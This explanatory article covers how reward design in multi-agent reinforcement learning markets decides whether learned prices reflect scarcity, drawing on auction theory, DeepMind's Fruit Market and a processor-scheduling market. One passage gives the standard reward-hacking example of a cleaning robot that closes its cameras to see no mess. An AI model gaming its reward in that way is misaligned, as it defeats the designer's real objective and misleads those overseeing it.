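# Reward design in multi-agent reinforcement learning markets: when learned prices stop reporting scarcity

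## Prices, scarcity and learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to get higher scores. Researchers and companies have put such programs, known as agents, into markets where they bid for resources such as processor time, advertising slots, pollution permits or the right to steer a robot. Such a market can allocate resources without a central controller, and its designers often hope that the prices the agents learn will also reflect how scarce the traded resource is.

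Whether learned prices reflect scarcity depends heavily on the reward, the number each agent learns to maximise. A person who overpays has less money afterwards, but overpaying does not count against a program unless its designer makes the reward fall when the program pays.

### What a price can pass on

Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for treating prices as information in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that running an economy is hard mainly because knowledge of wants and resources is scattered among people who each understand their own part of the economy, such as the shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty. If one person knew all of it, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic.

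In Hayek's example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. Hayek thought it very significant that users of tin don't need to know which happened. The price of tin rises, so they use less of it, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for tin and then to the substitutes for those, although hardly anyone knows the cause. He compared a producer in this position to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He claimed that people "move in the right direction", but wrote that the mechanism works less well as prices grow rigid and that the adjustments probably never match the economist's ideal.

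In Hayek's tin example, users cut back because more expensive tin reduces their profits. Hayek had no reason to dwell on this step, since firms that use tin have to pay for it, but it is the step most likely to be missing when the bidders are software.

### Clearing prices and shadow prices

Scarcity is how far demand for a resource exceeds its supply at a given moment, and the clearing price is the price at which demand equals supply. For example, four buyers each want one unit of a resource. A unit is worth 8 to the first buyer, 6 to the second, 4 to the third and 2 to the fourth. Each bids what a unit is worth to it, and the units go to the highest bidders.

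| Units on sale | Values served | Total value | Gain from one more unit | Highest losing bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8, 6 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 (nobody loses) |

With one unit on sale, any price between 6 and 8 leaves one willing buyer, so a range of prices clears the market. The highest losing bid is the bottom of that range. It falls from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0 as supply grows, and at each step it equals the gain from one more unit.

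That gain is the shadow price. If $V(m)$ is the greatest total value that $m$ units can produce, the shadow price of a further unit is $V(m+1) - V(m)$, which in this example is the value of the first buyer turned away. The idea came from production planning. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, credits the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich with showing in 1939 that the best solution of a planning problem has a set of such prices, one for each resource, intermediate commodity and end-product. Each price measures how much the optimum would improve if slightly more of that good were available. Koopmans also lists the conditions these prices satisfy in the simplest (linear) model. One that matters a good deal for learned prices is that a good that is not fully used has a price of zero. The last row of the table is a boundary case, where supply just meets demand and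 a fifth unit would sit idle.

Shadow prices are attractive for delegating decisions to many agents. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1975 economics prize, Bentzel explained Kantorovich's conclusion that planners could leave production decisions to lower levels without loss of efficiency if the people there used shadow prices to work out what was profitable. A computer cluster poses much the same problem. The agent in charge of a job may know how urgent that job is but not how urgent the others are, and a good price would help it decide whether to run the job now or wait.

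If every buyer's value in the example doubled, every price would double too, but the same number of buyers would go without. So a price isolates the effect of supply only while values stay fixed. The price also doesn't depend on the winner's own value. With one unit on sale, raising the top value from 8 to 80 leaves the price at 6, the highest losing bid.

### What the winner pays

The table is based on the assumption that buyers bid their true values. Whether they have reason to do so depends on the payment rule. In both first-price and second-price auctions, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

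Under the second rule, a bidder does best by bidding its true value, as William Vickrey showed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding below its value can lose it a purchase worth more to it than the price, while bidding above can add only purchases that cost more than they are worth to it. Vickrey extended the rule to several identical units by charging every winner the first rejected bid, shown in the last column of the table. The extension requires that bidders don't collude and that no buyer wants more than one unit. A buyer who wants two has a reason to understate the value of the second, because that bid may set the price of the first.

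Choosing a bid is harder in a first-price auction. A lower bid saves money but wins less often, and the best bid depends on what rivals do (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats*, 2020). Vickrey solved a simple case in which $N$ bidders draw their values at random from the same range, starting at zero, with every value equally likely. Each should bid $(N-1)/N$ of its value. With four bidders, a buyer who values the item at 8 should bid 6. Each bidder's bid equals the value it would expect its strongest rival to have if its own value were the highest, so the average price is the same as in a second-price auction.

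Prices can reflect scarcity under either rule. When winners pay the first rejected bid, the price can change with supply even if the bids stay at 8, 6, 4 and 2, because supply determines which bid is the first to be rejected. When winners pay their own bids, the price changes only if the bidders change their bids, which requires them to know or learn how strong the competition is.

### How agents learn to bid

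A learning agent can replace the buyer who values the good at 6. Its action is a bid, and its reward might be 6 minus the price if it wins and zero if it loses. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a bid. Training changes the policy to increase total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The agent also has to explore, which means trying bids that don't currently look best, because otherwise it would never learn what they earn.

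Two common training methods are Q-learning and PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every step. PPO adjusts the policy directly. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how much a single update can change the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) groups Q-learning under value learning and PPO under policy-gradient and actor-critic methods.

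Everything outside the agent counts as its environment. In a market, this includes the other bidders and the rule that clears the market, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Treating the other bidders as part of the environment is convenient, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this simplification is correct while their strategies are fixed and wrong during a training run in which they all change at once. Suppose that in a first-price auction our agent finds that its rival always bids 4, and settles on bidding 4.1. The rival, now losing, learns to bid 5, which makes our agent's estimate of the value of bidding 4.1 out of date.

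Second-price auctions remove the need to outguess rivals, but they don't make learning quick. Against a rival that bids 4, our agent earns 2 whether it bids 5, 6 or 7. It can learn to tell those bids apart only when a rival's bid falls among them. An agent with a sensible reward can therefore bid badly for a long time, so a strange price doesn't by itself show that the reward is bad.

What the agent can observe also matters. Rawat separates the training phase, in which the policy changes, from the execution phase, in which it is frozen. If a frozen bidder's inputs include no information about supply, it will make the same bids even after half the processors have failed. Under a first-rejected-bid rule, the price could still rise, because the number of working processors determines which bid is the first to be rejected. If winners paid their own bids, the price could not rise to reflect the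 shortage.

### When the reward leaves out the price

Rawat distinguishes utility in economics from reward in reinforcement learning, a difference directly relevant to learned prices. Economists treat utility as something people already have and try to infer it from people's choices. In reinforcement learning, someone specifies the reward function from outside, so it can be wrong in a way that a person's preferences, on the economists' account, cannot.

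A reward is misspecified if maximising it produces behaviour the designer did not want. In a standard example, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its cameras. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a more formal test, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the designer's true objective.

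The market with four buyers fails that test if the reward leaves out the payment. When two units are on sale and each winner pays the first rejected bid, the buyer who values a unit at 4 loses, and its bid sets the price. It could win by bidding 7, but it would then pay 6 and receive a reward of −2, so it keeps its bid at 4. If the payment is removed from the reward, winning brings this buyer 4 and losing brings 0, so it gains by bidding 7. The buyer who values a unit at 6 then has the same reason to raise its bid, and so do the others, until every bid reaches the market's maximum, say 10. The first rejected bid is then 10 whether one, two or three units are on sale. The allocation also gets worse, because ties at the maximum have to be broken at random. A single unit then yields an average value of 5, compared with 8 under truthful bidding.

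The reward in that story leaves out the payment, which cuts the connection between supply and behaviour. In any learning market, it is therefore useful to trace how a change in supply affects the reward of the agent that sets the price. Suppose the reward includes the payment and supply falls from three units to two. The reward of the buyer worth 4 drops from 2 to 0, and the two remaining winners each pay 4 instead of 2. Overbidding would cost any of these buyers money, so their bids still reflect what a unit is worth to them. Without the payment, a shortage still affects the buyers who miss out on a unit, but they learn only to bid more.

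A reward can also allocate units well enough while producing prices that don't reflect scarcity. Suppose that winners pay their own bids, the reward ignores the payment, and no agent may bid above its own value. Bids will tend to rise to the agents' values. The right buyers get the units, but a winning buyer who values a unit at 8 pays 8 whether units are plentiful or scarce. One processor-trading experiment used a reward close to this, which did not depend on the size of a bid up to a ceiling. Whether such a reward is misspecified depends on what the designer wanted to use the price for.

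Similar prices on a single day can therefore mean quite different things. The table below shows what the buyer who values a unit at 8 would pay in four markets as supply grows. In the third market, a single seller knows all four values, has no costs, posts one price and may hold units back.

| What the price reports | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity (first rejected bid, truthful bids) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
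| Value (each winner pays its own value) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Market power (one seller, posted price) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Next to nothing (every bid at the cap of 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The seller's row follows from the revenue at each price. Selling two units at 6 or three at 4 brings in 12, while selling all four at 2 brings in only 8. At either of the first two prices, a seller with four units leaves at least one unsold and still charges a positive price, which breaks Koopmans' condition that a good in surplus should cost nothing. The reward is correctly specified from the seller's point of view, because it matches what the seller's owner wants. The condition fails because the seller lacks competition.

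In the bottom row, the zero under four units shows only that there was no shortage. A shortage of one unit produces the same price as a shortage of three.

Real markets blend these cases, and a mix of scarcity and market power is hard to spot because the price moves in the right direction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a survey of electricity auctions by Holmberg and Newbery, which found that sellers' markups over cost are typically small when there is plenty of spare capacity and much larger when capacity runs short. An observer who checked only that prices rose in a shortage would judge such a market sound, even though part of the rise came from sellers' greater market power.

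## A simulated market in which learned prices follow scarcity

Learned prices can follow scarcity even when the reward contains no term for the price. The best-documented case is Fruit Market, a simulated world that Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind described in May 2022 in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. To test whether general-purpose learning agents would discover production and barter for themselves, they gave the agents no knowledge of markets. Where apple trees were scarce, the agents came to give more bananas for an apple. This happened only under particular rules, and the runs in which prices failed to move help explain why prices followed scarcity in the others.

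### How Fruit Market works

Fruit Market is a grid of tiles with apple trees and banana trees in random places and rings of water between them. Ten players share it for an episode of 1,000 time steps. Five are Apple Farmers and five are Banana Farmers, and each role is good at harvesting one fruit but prefers to eat the other.

| Role | Chance per step of harvesting a ripe apple tree | Chance per step of harvesting a ripe banana tree | Reward for eating an apple | Reward for eating a banana |
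|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Farmer | 100% | 5% | 1 | 8 |
| Banana Farmer | 5% | 100% | 8 | 1 |

A player that stands on a ripe tree harvests two fruits into its inventory, and the tree takes 50 steps to ripen again. The player can eat, carry or trade the fruit. Eating is the only source of positive reward. A player loses 0.25 reward for each tile it walks and 1 for each step in water. After 30 steps without eating, it loses 1 per step until it eats.

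To trade, a player posts an offer such as "1 apple for 2 bananas", with at most three of each fruit. It can only offer fruit it holds. Two offers are compatible if each gives at least as much as the other asks. When players within four tiles of each other have compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit in one step, starting with the most generous partners and moving the smallest quantities that satisfy both. There is no money, so the price of an apple is the number of bananas exchanged for it. A single exchange has seven possible prices, from 1/3 to 3.

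Each run trained sixteen agents, each with its own neural network, for about 800 million steps per agent. Training used V-MPO, which, like PPO, limits how much one update can change the policy.

### Why giving up a fruit costs something

Agents get no reward for the prices they trade at. An Apple Farmer that sells an apple for three bananas is rewarded only when it later eats the bananas. The reward formula leaves out payment, as the faulty one did in the market with four buyers. But here paying still reduces an agent's later reward, because a Banana Farmer can no longer eat or trade the bananas it hands over.

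The rewards for eating fruit don't determine the price on their own. An Apple Farmer gets 1 from eating an apple and 8 from eating a banana, so it gains by selling an apple for anything above 1/8 of a banana. A Banana Farmer gains by buying an apple for anything below 8 bananas. All seven possible prices lie well inside that range. As Johanson and colleagues point out, a population could have traded one for one in every run, regardless of the number of trees, and everyone would still have been better off than without trade.

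Opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of whatever an agent gives up, narrows the range. Suppose a Banana Farmer could add a second banana to its offer for an apple. If apples are plentiful, that banana could buy another apple, which is worth 8 to the farmer. If no other apples are available, the best alternative is to eat the banana for a reward of 1. Because a shortage lowers the opportunity cost of the second banana from 8 to 1, Banana Farmers have reason to raise their offers when apples are scarce, and Apple Farmers that ask for more will find takers.

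Walking adds another opportunity cost, which is what Johanson and colleagues mostly mean by the term. Without this cost, an Apple Farmer would pick as many apples as it could at any price, so a higher price could not lead it to pick more.

### Changing the supply of fruit

In the standard setting, each kind of tree has a 15% chance of appearing on each empty tile. Johanson and colleagues multiplied this chance for apple trees by each of seven factors from 0.2 to 5 while keeping the chance for banana trees fixed, then did the reverse. They trained a new population from scratch in each of the fourteen runs.

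With equally common trees, the price settled at one banana per apple. The population changed its offers several times along the way, trading one for one, then two for two, then briefly three apples for two bananas, and finally three for three. Doubling the apple trees lowered the price of an apple to about 0.67 bananas, and doubling the banana trees raised it to about 1.5 (a later passage in the paper transposes these two figures). Across the rest of the range, apples also cost more than one banana when apple trees were rare and less when they were common.

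Extra apples mostly benefited the agents that bought them. In the run with twice as many apple trees, Banana Farmers earned just under 2,000 per episode from eating apples, while Apple Farmers earned just over 1,000 from eating bananas.

Production responded far less than price. When only the number of banana trees changed, the price of apples moved but apple harvests changed little. Trade also weakened at the extremes. With banana trees at a fifth of their usual rate, agents traded almost no apples, and with five times the usual number of apple trees, the agents that picked the apples ate about a third of them.

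These are single runs, so any one price could be off by a step. They are an exercise in what economists call comparative statics, which compares settled markets under different conditions and leaves out the transition between them. The Fruit Market runs show only that populations trained under scarcity arrive at different prices from populations trained under plenty. Johanson and colleagues did not remove apple trees while a trained population was trading, and they left changes during a run to future work. The runs therefore don't show whether a learned price would move when supply falls, which is what users of tin need in Hayek's example when a mine closes.

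Johanson and colleagues also varied how much the agents wanted apples, but the results fit microeconomic predictions less well. Multiplying the apple reward for everyone changed the price consistently but had almost no effect on production. At five times the usual reward, many Apple Farmers ate their own apples. When only Banana Farmers got the higher reward, neither price nor production rose, although an apple now gave them a reward of up to 40. The researchers had expected Banana Farmers to outbid one another, and counted this as a failure to behave as microeconomics predicts.

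A simple model makes the flat price less surprising. Suppose that $A$ apples and $B$ bananas reach the market and that each side wants only the other's fruit. At a price of $p$ bananas per apple, the Banana Farmers can buy $B/p$ apples. The Apple Farmers sell all $A$ of theirs, so the market clears when

$$\frac{B}{p} = A, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = \frac{B}{A}.$$

The reward for eating an apple doesn't appear in the formula. Raising it from 8 to 40 makes this apple more attractive, but also the next apple that the banana could buy, so the opportunity cost rises too. The price should rise only if Banana Farmers respond by harvesting more bananas, and harvests in this world depend almost entirely on the number of trees. However, cutting the Banana Farmers' apple reward to a half or a third did lower the price, which the formula doesn't predict.

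The formula also shows that barter prices can reflect only relative scarcity. If a blight halved both harvests, $B/A$ would stay the same, and so would the price.

### Prices that differ from place to place

The agents also learned local prices. Johanson and colleagues built maps with three regions in a row: one where 90% of the trees bore apples, one split evenly between apple and banana trees, and one where 90% bore bananas. They varied the barriers between the regions. Agents could trade across a thin wall but not walk through it, while a thick wall blocked both trade and movement.

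| Barrier | Bananas per apple, apple-rich region | Neutral region | Banana-rich region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin walls | between 0.67 and 1 | about 1, with very few trades away from the walls | between 1 and 1.5 |
| Thick walls | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |

An Apple Farmer that can carry its apples to the neutral region has little reason to sell one at home for a third of a banana, but a thick wall removes that alternative. The prices of 0.33 and 3 are also the lowest and highest that the offers allow. If harvests in the apple-rich region matched the trees, $B/A$ would be about 1/9, so the clearing price was probably lower than any price the agents could post. A region with an even larger share of apple trees would have produced the same 0.33.

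Another set of runs tested how an outside alternative affects prices. Apple and banana trees were equally common, but Johanson and colleagues added a "marketplace", a fixed trader with unlimited fruit that bought and sold at one price. When it stood in the middle of the map and paid three bananas per apple, every exchange took place at that price, including those between players, because an Apple Farmer had no reason to take less from a neighbour. The trader's influence stayed strong as the researchers moved it outwards among the trees, but fell quickly once it stood on the barren ground beyond them. When it was at the most distant spot, apples sold for three bananas beside it and one everywhere else. The number of trees was the same throughout, so the price was following the sellers' best alternative. That alternative usually depends on scarcity, but a trader with unlimited fruit can make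 it independent of scarcity.

Price differences between regions gave some agents a new way to earn. On the map with thin walls, Johanson and colleagues cut the number of trees in the neutral region by three quarters. Three apples then mostly sold for one banana on one side, while two apples sold for three bananas on the other. A neutral agent could buy three apples with one banana, sell two of them for three bananas and keep the third. Four of the eight neutral agents learned this trade early and a fifth learned it late. The two Apple Farmers that learned it early bought slightly more than half of their apples instead of picking them, and earned 22% more than the other two. Neutral Banana Farmers that traded in both directions earned 32% more than those that did not.

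Johanson and colleagues describe this as learning to "buy low and sell high". An agent had to give up the fruit it most liked to eat for a later gain. The behaviour also suggests that the regional prices held usable information, because agents that acted on the difference did better. But no agent became a merchant when the neutral region kept at least half its trees. None did on the open map either, even in a run where two very different prices had emerged.

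### What the result depends on

Opportunity cost gives agents a reason to adjust their prices, but they still have to discover trade and then find better prices. The ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, show that either step can easily fail.

Removing the hunger penalty ended nearly all trade, although trained agents almost never incurred it. Johanson and colleagues suspected two causes. Without hunger as a reason to carry spare fruit, agents might eat fruit as soon as they picked it and have none left to try out offers. Apple Farmers might also spend their time on slow banana harvests and have few apples to sell. To separate these causes, the researchers removed hunger and also prevented agents from harvesting the fruit they preferred. Trade then emerged, but later than with hunger, so both causes probably played a part.

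When Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty for walking, the supply curve became almost vertical, because prices still differed from run to run but harvests hardly did. Scarcity can therefore affect the price through the fruit that agents give up, even when labour carries no penalty. The penalty matters for the reverse effect, in which a higher price leads to a larger harvest. When it was raised from 0.25 to 1 per tile, agents mostly stopped trading, and the few remaining exchanges were close to one for one regardless of which trees were scarce. With the fixed marketplace present, agents facing the same high penalty did trade, and their production rose smoothly with the price. Johanson and colleagues think the obstacle was learning to trade with partners that were still learning.

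The learning method mattered as much as any cost. Agents trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an older method, never learned to trade. Eight of the sixteen never scored better than −970, which is what an agent gets by standing still and starving. In earlier and simpler versions of Fruit Market, A2C agents had sometimes traded, but they offered to swap fruit one for one, however common each kind was. Agents can therefore fail to learn to respond to scarcity even when they have an incentive to.

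Johanson and colleagues also tried several ways of making and matching offers.

| Trading rule | Trade | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: compatible offers match, most generous first | Emerged across the range, though thin at the extremes | Moved with the supply of both fruits |
| Only exact mirror-image offers match | Absent or nearly so in 4 of 14 runs | Often stuck at 1, sometimes moved the wrong way |
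| Agents can also accept a posted offer outright | Emerged, with more exchanges in the standard setting | Moved, but favoured the role that posted the offers |
| Agents build an offer one fruit at a time | Emerged in only 4 of 14 runs | Stayed near 1 |
| Agents drop fruit or hand it over, with no offers | Did not emerge | None |

The mirror-image rule shows why the matching procedure matters. Under the standard rule, a Banana Farmer that offers two bananas for an apple moves ahead of its rivals, and it still pays only one if the seller asks for one. A farmer therefore risks little by trying a higher offer, and once some farmers offer two bananas, a seller that asks for two gets them. Under the mirror-image rule, a farmer that offers more trades with nobody until a seller changes its own offer to match. Populations under this rule tended to stay with whichever price they found first. With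 two or five times the usual number of banana trees, an apple should have cost more than one banana, but it cost 0.67.

Letting agents accept offers distorted prices more subtly. In all fourteen runs, one role ended up making every offer while the other only accepted, and the price shifted in favour of the role making the offers. With equally common trees, apples sold for about 0.83 bananas, and Banana Farmers earned nearly 1,500 per episode, against just over 1,000 for Apple Farmers. Where one fruit was rarer, its producers made the offers in every run but one, so the price usually exaggerated the shortage. Part of the price movement came from bargaining power, as with the markups in electricity auctions.

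### Later versions and a market with money

Work since 2022 has mostly extended Fruit Market instead of repeating its price experiments. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a public collection of multi-agent test environments, includes a version in which crossing water uses up stamina. According to the documentation for a later port, *Fruit Market*, players can get stuck in familiar failures, such as eating only their own fruit or waiting near partners without ever posting a matching offer.

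Agents in Fruit Market did not learn to trade by dropping food and picking it up, but agents in a different setting did. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four agents to collect two foods that were worth far more eaten together than apart. The agents could exchange food only by dropping it and picking it up. Heavy penalties for being in the dark kept them around a campfire at night with little else to do. After about 55,000 training iterations, they began to swap. Each dropped half a unit of food, and the partners changed places to pick up what the other had left. When Garbus and Pollack weakened the pressure to gather at the campfire, reciprocal exchange didn't emerge. Their experiment examined how trade begins and did not test whether its terms follow scarcity.

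*Adaptive Agents in Spatial Double-Auction Markets* (Mastio, Saves and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence on prices from a different kind of market. It simulated 40 firms trading an industrial by-product for money. Buyers followed a fixed rule, taking the best offer below a personal limit tied to an outside market price of 100. Sellers learned what to charge, and each was rewarded with its sales revenue minus transport costs and a disposal fee for every unsold unit, so a seller that charged too much had to pay to dispose of what it didn't sell.

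When demand was twice supply, prices stayed close to the outside market price, and changing the disposal fee made little difference. When demand was half of supply, sellers cut their prices to avoid the fee. In areas dense with firms, prices could fall below zero, meaning sellers paid buyers to take the material. Opportunity cost explains these prices, as it does in Fruit Market. A seller who turns down a low offer in a glut has to pay for disposal, but in a shortage can sell to another buyer at nearly the full outside price.

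Mastio and colleagues varied five conditions across 20,000 simulations. Scarcity alone explained 24.6% of the variation in price, and about 52% together with its main interactions with other conditions. The density of firms alone explained 20.5%. Where firms were far apart, prices stayed near the outside market price almost regardless of supply, so a high price could mean either that the material was scarce or that few competing sellers were nearby.

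## A processor market in which raising a bid costs nothing

In Fruit Market, an agent that paid more had less fruit left. In a market for processor time, a bid is only a number, and raising it lowers an agent's reward only if the designer writes the reward that way. Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid (2022), in *Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system*, tested two reward formulas for the part of each agent that chooses bids, one that falls as the bid rises and one that doesn't. They ran each formula with scarce processors and with twice as many. The price was lower with more processors under the first formula, but under the second it was the highest permitted in both cases.

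The experiment therefore shows unusually directly that the reward can determine whether a learned price responds to supply. It is less clear what the responsive price measured, because jobs outnumbered processors in both cases.

### Jobs, cores and offers

Scheduling means deciding which waiting job runs next and on which core (the part of a processor that runs one job at a time). In this market, each job has a length (the number of time steps it needs on a core) and a priority (the value of finishing it). Each agent has a few slots for jobs, and new jobs refill the slots. When an agent's job finishes, the agent receives the job's priority as reward.

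To get a job onto a core, an agent offers an amount of reward and states the time until payment. If another agent is using the core, that agent can accept or refuse. If the core is idle, it belongs to the auctioneer, a fixed, non-learning program that gives it to the highest bidder. An agent loses any core it stops using, so agents can't hoard idle cores. A buyer owes the amount it offered, as in a first-price auction. The environment records these debts for each core and settles them all when a job finishes there, so trading moves reward between agents without creating any.

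The design grew out of an earlier "action market", which *Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) tested with up to 16 agents. In that market, one agent could offer to pay another a predetermined price for taking a particular action. Buyer and seller acted at the same moment, so the seller had to guess whether anybody wanted the action. According to Kölle and colleagues, some buyers learned to exploit this by suddenly withdrawing their offers, which left sellers working unpaid until cooperation broke down. In the processor market, an agent sees an offer before deciding whether to accept it.

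Kölle and colleagues first tested whether trading helped when they fixed each price at the job's priority. Long, low-priority jobs were common and blocked the cores, so the rarer, short, high-priority jobs had to wait. When the agents could trade, the high-priority jobs finished sooner than when the auctioneer worked alone, which showed that the agents could make good use of prices someone else had set.

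To let agents choose prices, Kölle and colleagues also had to divide each agent into small neural networks, which they trained with PPO. A single network making all of an agent's decisions at once would have had to choose among 441 combinations with two agents and two cores, and millions with four of each. One kind of small network decides which offers to accept for a core, and another decides which core to try to get for a job. In the experiments where agents set their own prices, a third kind, the price-setting network, chooses the bid, a whole number from zero to the highest priority of any job in the market.

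Each kind of network has its own reward. The network that picks a core receives the job's priority as its reward when the offer succeeds, whatever the bid was. The price-setting network's reward follows a separate formula, so the agent can owe a large sum for a core without any reduction in the reward of the network that chose the sum. In the market with four buyers, the faulty reward left out the payment for the whole buyer. Here the environment collects the payment, but it may never affect the reward of the network responsible for it.

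### Two rewards for the same bid

Let $p$ be the priority of the job that gets the core and $x$ the bid. The commercial reward is

$$R_1(p, x) = \begin{cases} p - x & \text{if } x \neq p \\ 0.5 & \text{if } x = p \end{cases}$$

The reward works like a trader's profit. The best bid is the smallest one that still wins, and a bid above the priority brings a negative reward.

The non-commercial reward is

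$$R_2(p, x) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } x \le p \\ p - x & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

Under this formula, the network receives a reward equal to the full priority for any winning bid up to that priority, and a smaller reward if it bids more.

The 0.5 in the commercial reward looks odd. By the ordinary rule, a bid of 4 for a job of priority 5 earns 1 and a bid of 5 would earn zero, but an exception gives bids equal to the priority 0.5. Kölle and colleagues don't explain why they added it. If a losing bid earns nothing, a network without the exception would earn the same by winning at 5 as by losing, and the exception makes winning slightly better.

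### Two cores and four

To test whether prices follow scarcity, Kölle and colleagues used a single type of job, with a priority of 5 and a length of five time steps. Two agents had three slots each, so six jobs competed for two cores in one setting and four in the other. Bids could range only from 0 to 5 because no job had a priority above 5. The published price curves are averages over ten independent runs.

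Under the commercial reward with two cores, the price rose to 5. The paper describes six price-setters bidding each other up because access to the cores was so contested. With four cores, the price settled at what the paper calls a significantly lower level, though its text gives no figure. Under the non-commercial reward, the price rose to 5 with either two or four cores.

Kölle and colleagues conclude that commercial prices can reflect scarcity, while non-commercial prices carry information about the priority of jobs. Their ten runs provide stronger evidence than the single runs of Fruit Market, but here too the agents trained separately under each level of supply. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen to the commercial price if two of four cores failed after training.

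### What a higher bid gains

The non-commercial result follows almost directly from the formula. The price-setting network receives a reward of 5 whether it wins with a bid of 3, 4 or 5. A higher bid wins more often, so even a slightly better chance of winning is a reason to bid more. Kölle and colleagues call the high price the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

The formula does contain a penalty for overbidding, but the penalty could not take effect in this experiment. It applies only to bids above the job's priority, and both the priority and the highest permitted bid were 5. The bids therefore show saturation, gathering at the top of the permitted range. Because the top of the range and the priority were the same number, this experiment can't separate a price that reports priority from a price stuck at the cap. (A further experiment by the same researchers,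 with three priorities, can.)

The non-commercial reward also does nothing to bring prices down. If there were a core for every job, any bid would win, and the network would receive 5 whether it bid 0 or 5. A price that had risen to 5 during a shortage could therefore stay there after the shortage ended. Under the commercial reward, the network would receive 5 if it bid 0 but only 0.5 if it bid 5.

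Under the commercial reward, the choice of bid depends on the chance of winning. A winning bid of 3 earns a reward of 2, a winning bid of 4 earns 1 and a winning bid of 5 earns 0.5. Raising the bid from 4 to 5 halves the reward for winning, so it is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance of winning.

How much a job gains by outbidding the others depends on the number of cores. The paper doesn't calculate this, but its formulas allow a rough estimate. Suppose that all the cores become free at once, that each price-setter cares only about its own job, that a losing bid earns nothing, and that the auctioneer breaks ties at random. If all six jobs bid 4, each has a one-in-three chance of winning when there are two cores and a two-in-three chance when there are four. A job that bids 5 while the others bid 4 is certain to win, which triples its chance with two cores but multiplies it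 by only 1.5 with four.

The same comparison works for every common bid:

| Bid made by all six jobs | Reward if it wins | Average reward, two cores | Average reward, four cores | Reward for bidding one more and winning for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | not permitted |

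With two cores, a network always gains by bidding one more than the others, so the price climbs to 5. With four cores, bidding higher helps when the common bid is 0 or 1, makes no difference at 2, and reduces the average reward at 3 and 4. Bidding less than everyone else doesn't help either, because the other five jobs are enough to fill four cores. A common bid of 2, 3, 4 or 5 could therefore last, and bids that start low would probably stop rising around 2 or 3. This agrees with what Kölle and colleagues found, though real training is messier than six networks all making the same bid.

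The odd 0.5 may well be responsible for the last step in the two-core result, from 4 to 5. Without it, a network bidding 4 would average 0.33 and gain nothing by moving to 5, so the price would probably have stopped at 4.

### A clearing price that would not have moved

Doubling the number of cores cuts the number of jobs left without one from four to two. By that measure scarcity falls, and so does the commercial price, as Kölle and colleagues say. But the shadow price, the gain from one more core, doesn't change.

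In the market with four buyers, extra supply reached buyers with lower values. Here all six jobs are worth 5, so a third or a fifth core would still serve a job worth 5. In a single auction with truthful bids, the first rejected bid stays at 5 until there is a core for every job, when it drops to zero.

| Cores | Jobs left out | Gain from one more core | Learned price, commercial reward | Learned price, non-commercial reward |
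|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | Significantly lower | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

On this benchmark the non-commercial price is right in both of the tested settings, though only by accident, since it would have been 5 anyway. The commercial price is right with two cores and too low with four. (This objection is an analysis of the published set-up, and Kölle and colleagues don't discuss it.)

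The error could mislead someone who used the price to plan. Suppose the four-core price were 3 and the operator could rent a fifth core for 4 per job. An operator who relied on the price would not rent the core, even though each additional job it finished would be worth 5.

The commercial price seems more likely to have measured the intensity of rivalry, meaning how much a bidder stands to lose by not outbidding the others. The price did move in the direction that scarcity would suggest. Rivalry and scarcity are related, but they can diverge, as they did in the industrial by-product market.

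Experiments with people suggest that the benchmark is realistic. Kimbrough and Smyth (2018), in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, review laboratory markets in which every buyer has the same value and every seller the same cost. The clearing price then lies at one end of the range between cost and value, however large the imbalance between buyers and sellers. In sessions that Vernon Smith ran in the 1960s, 11 buyers faced 13, 16 or 19 sellers, and prices converged to the clearing price in all three cases. Kimbrough and Smyth ran new sessions with four buyers and four sellers, and prices still converged fairly reliably when everyone knew everyone else's values and costs. Prices consistently departed from the clearing price only when traders had market power, meaning that they could gain by holding units back.

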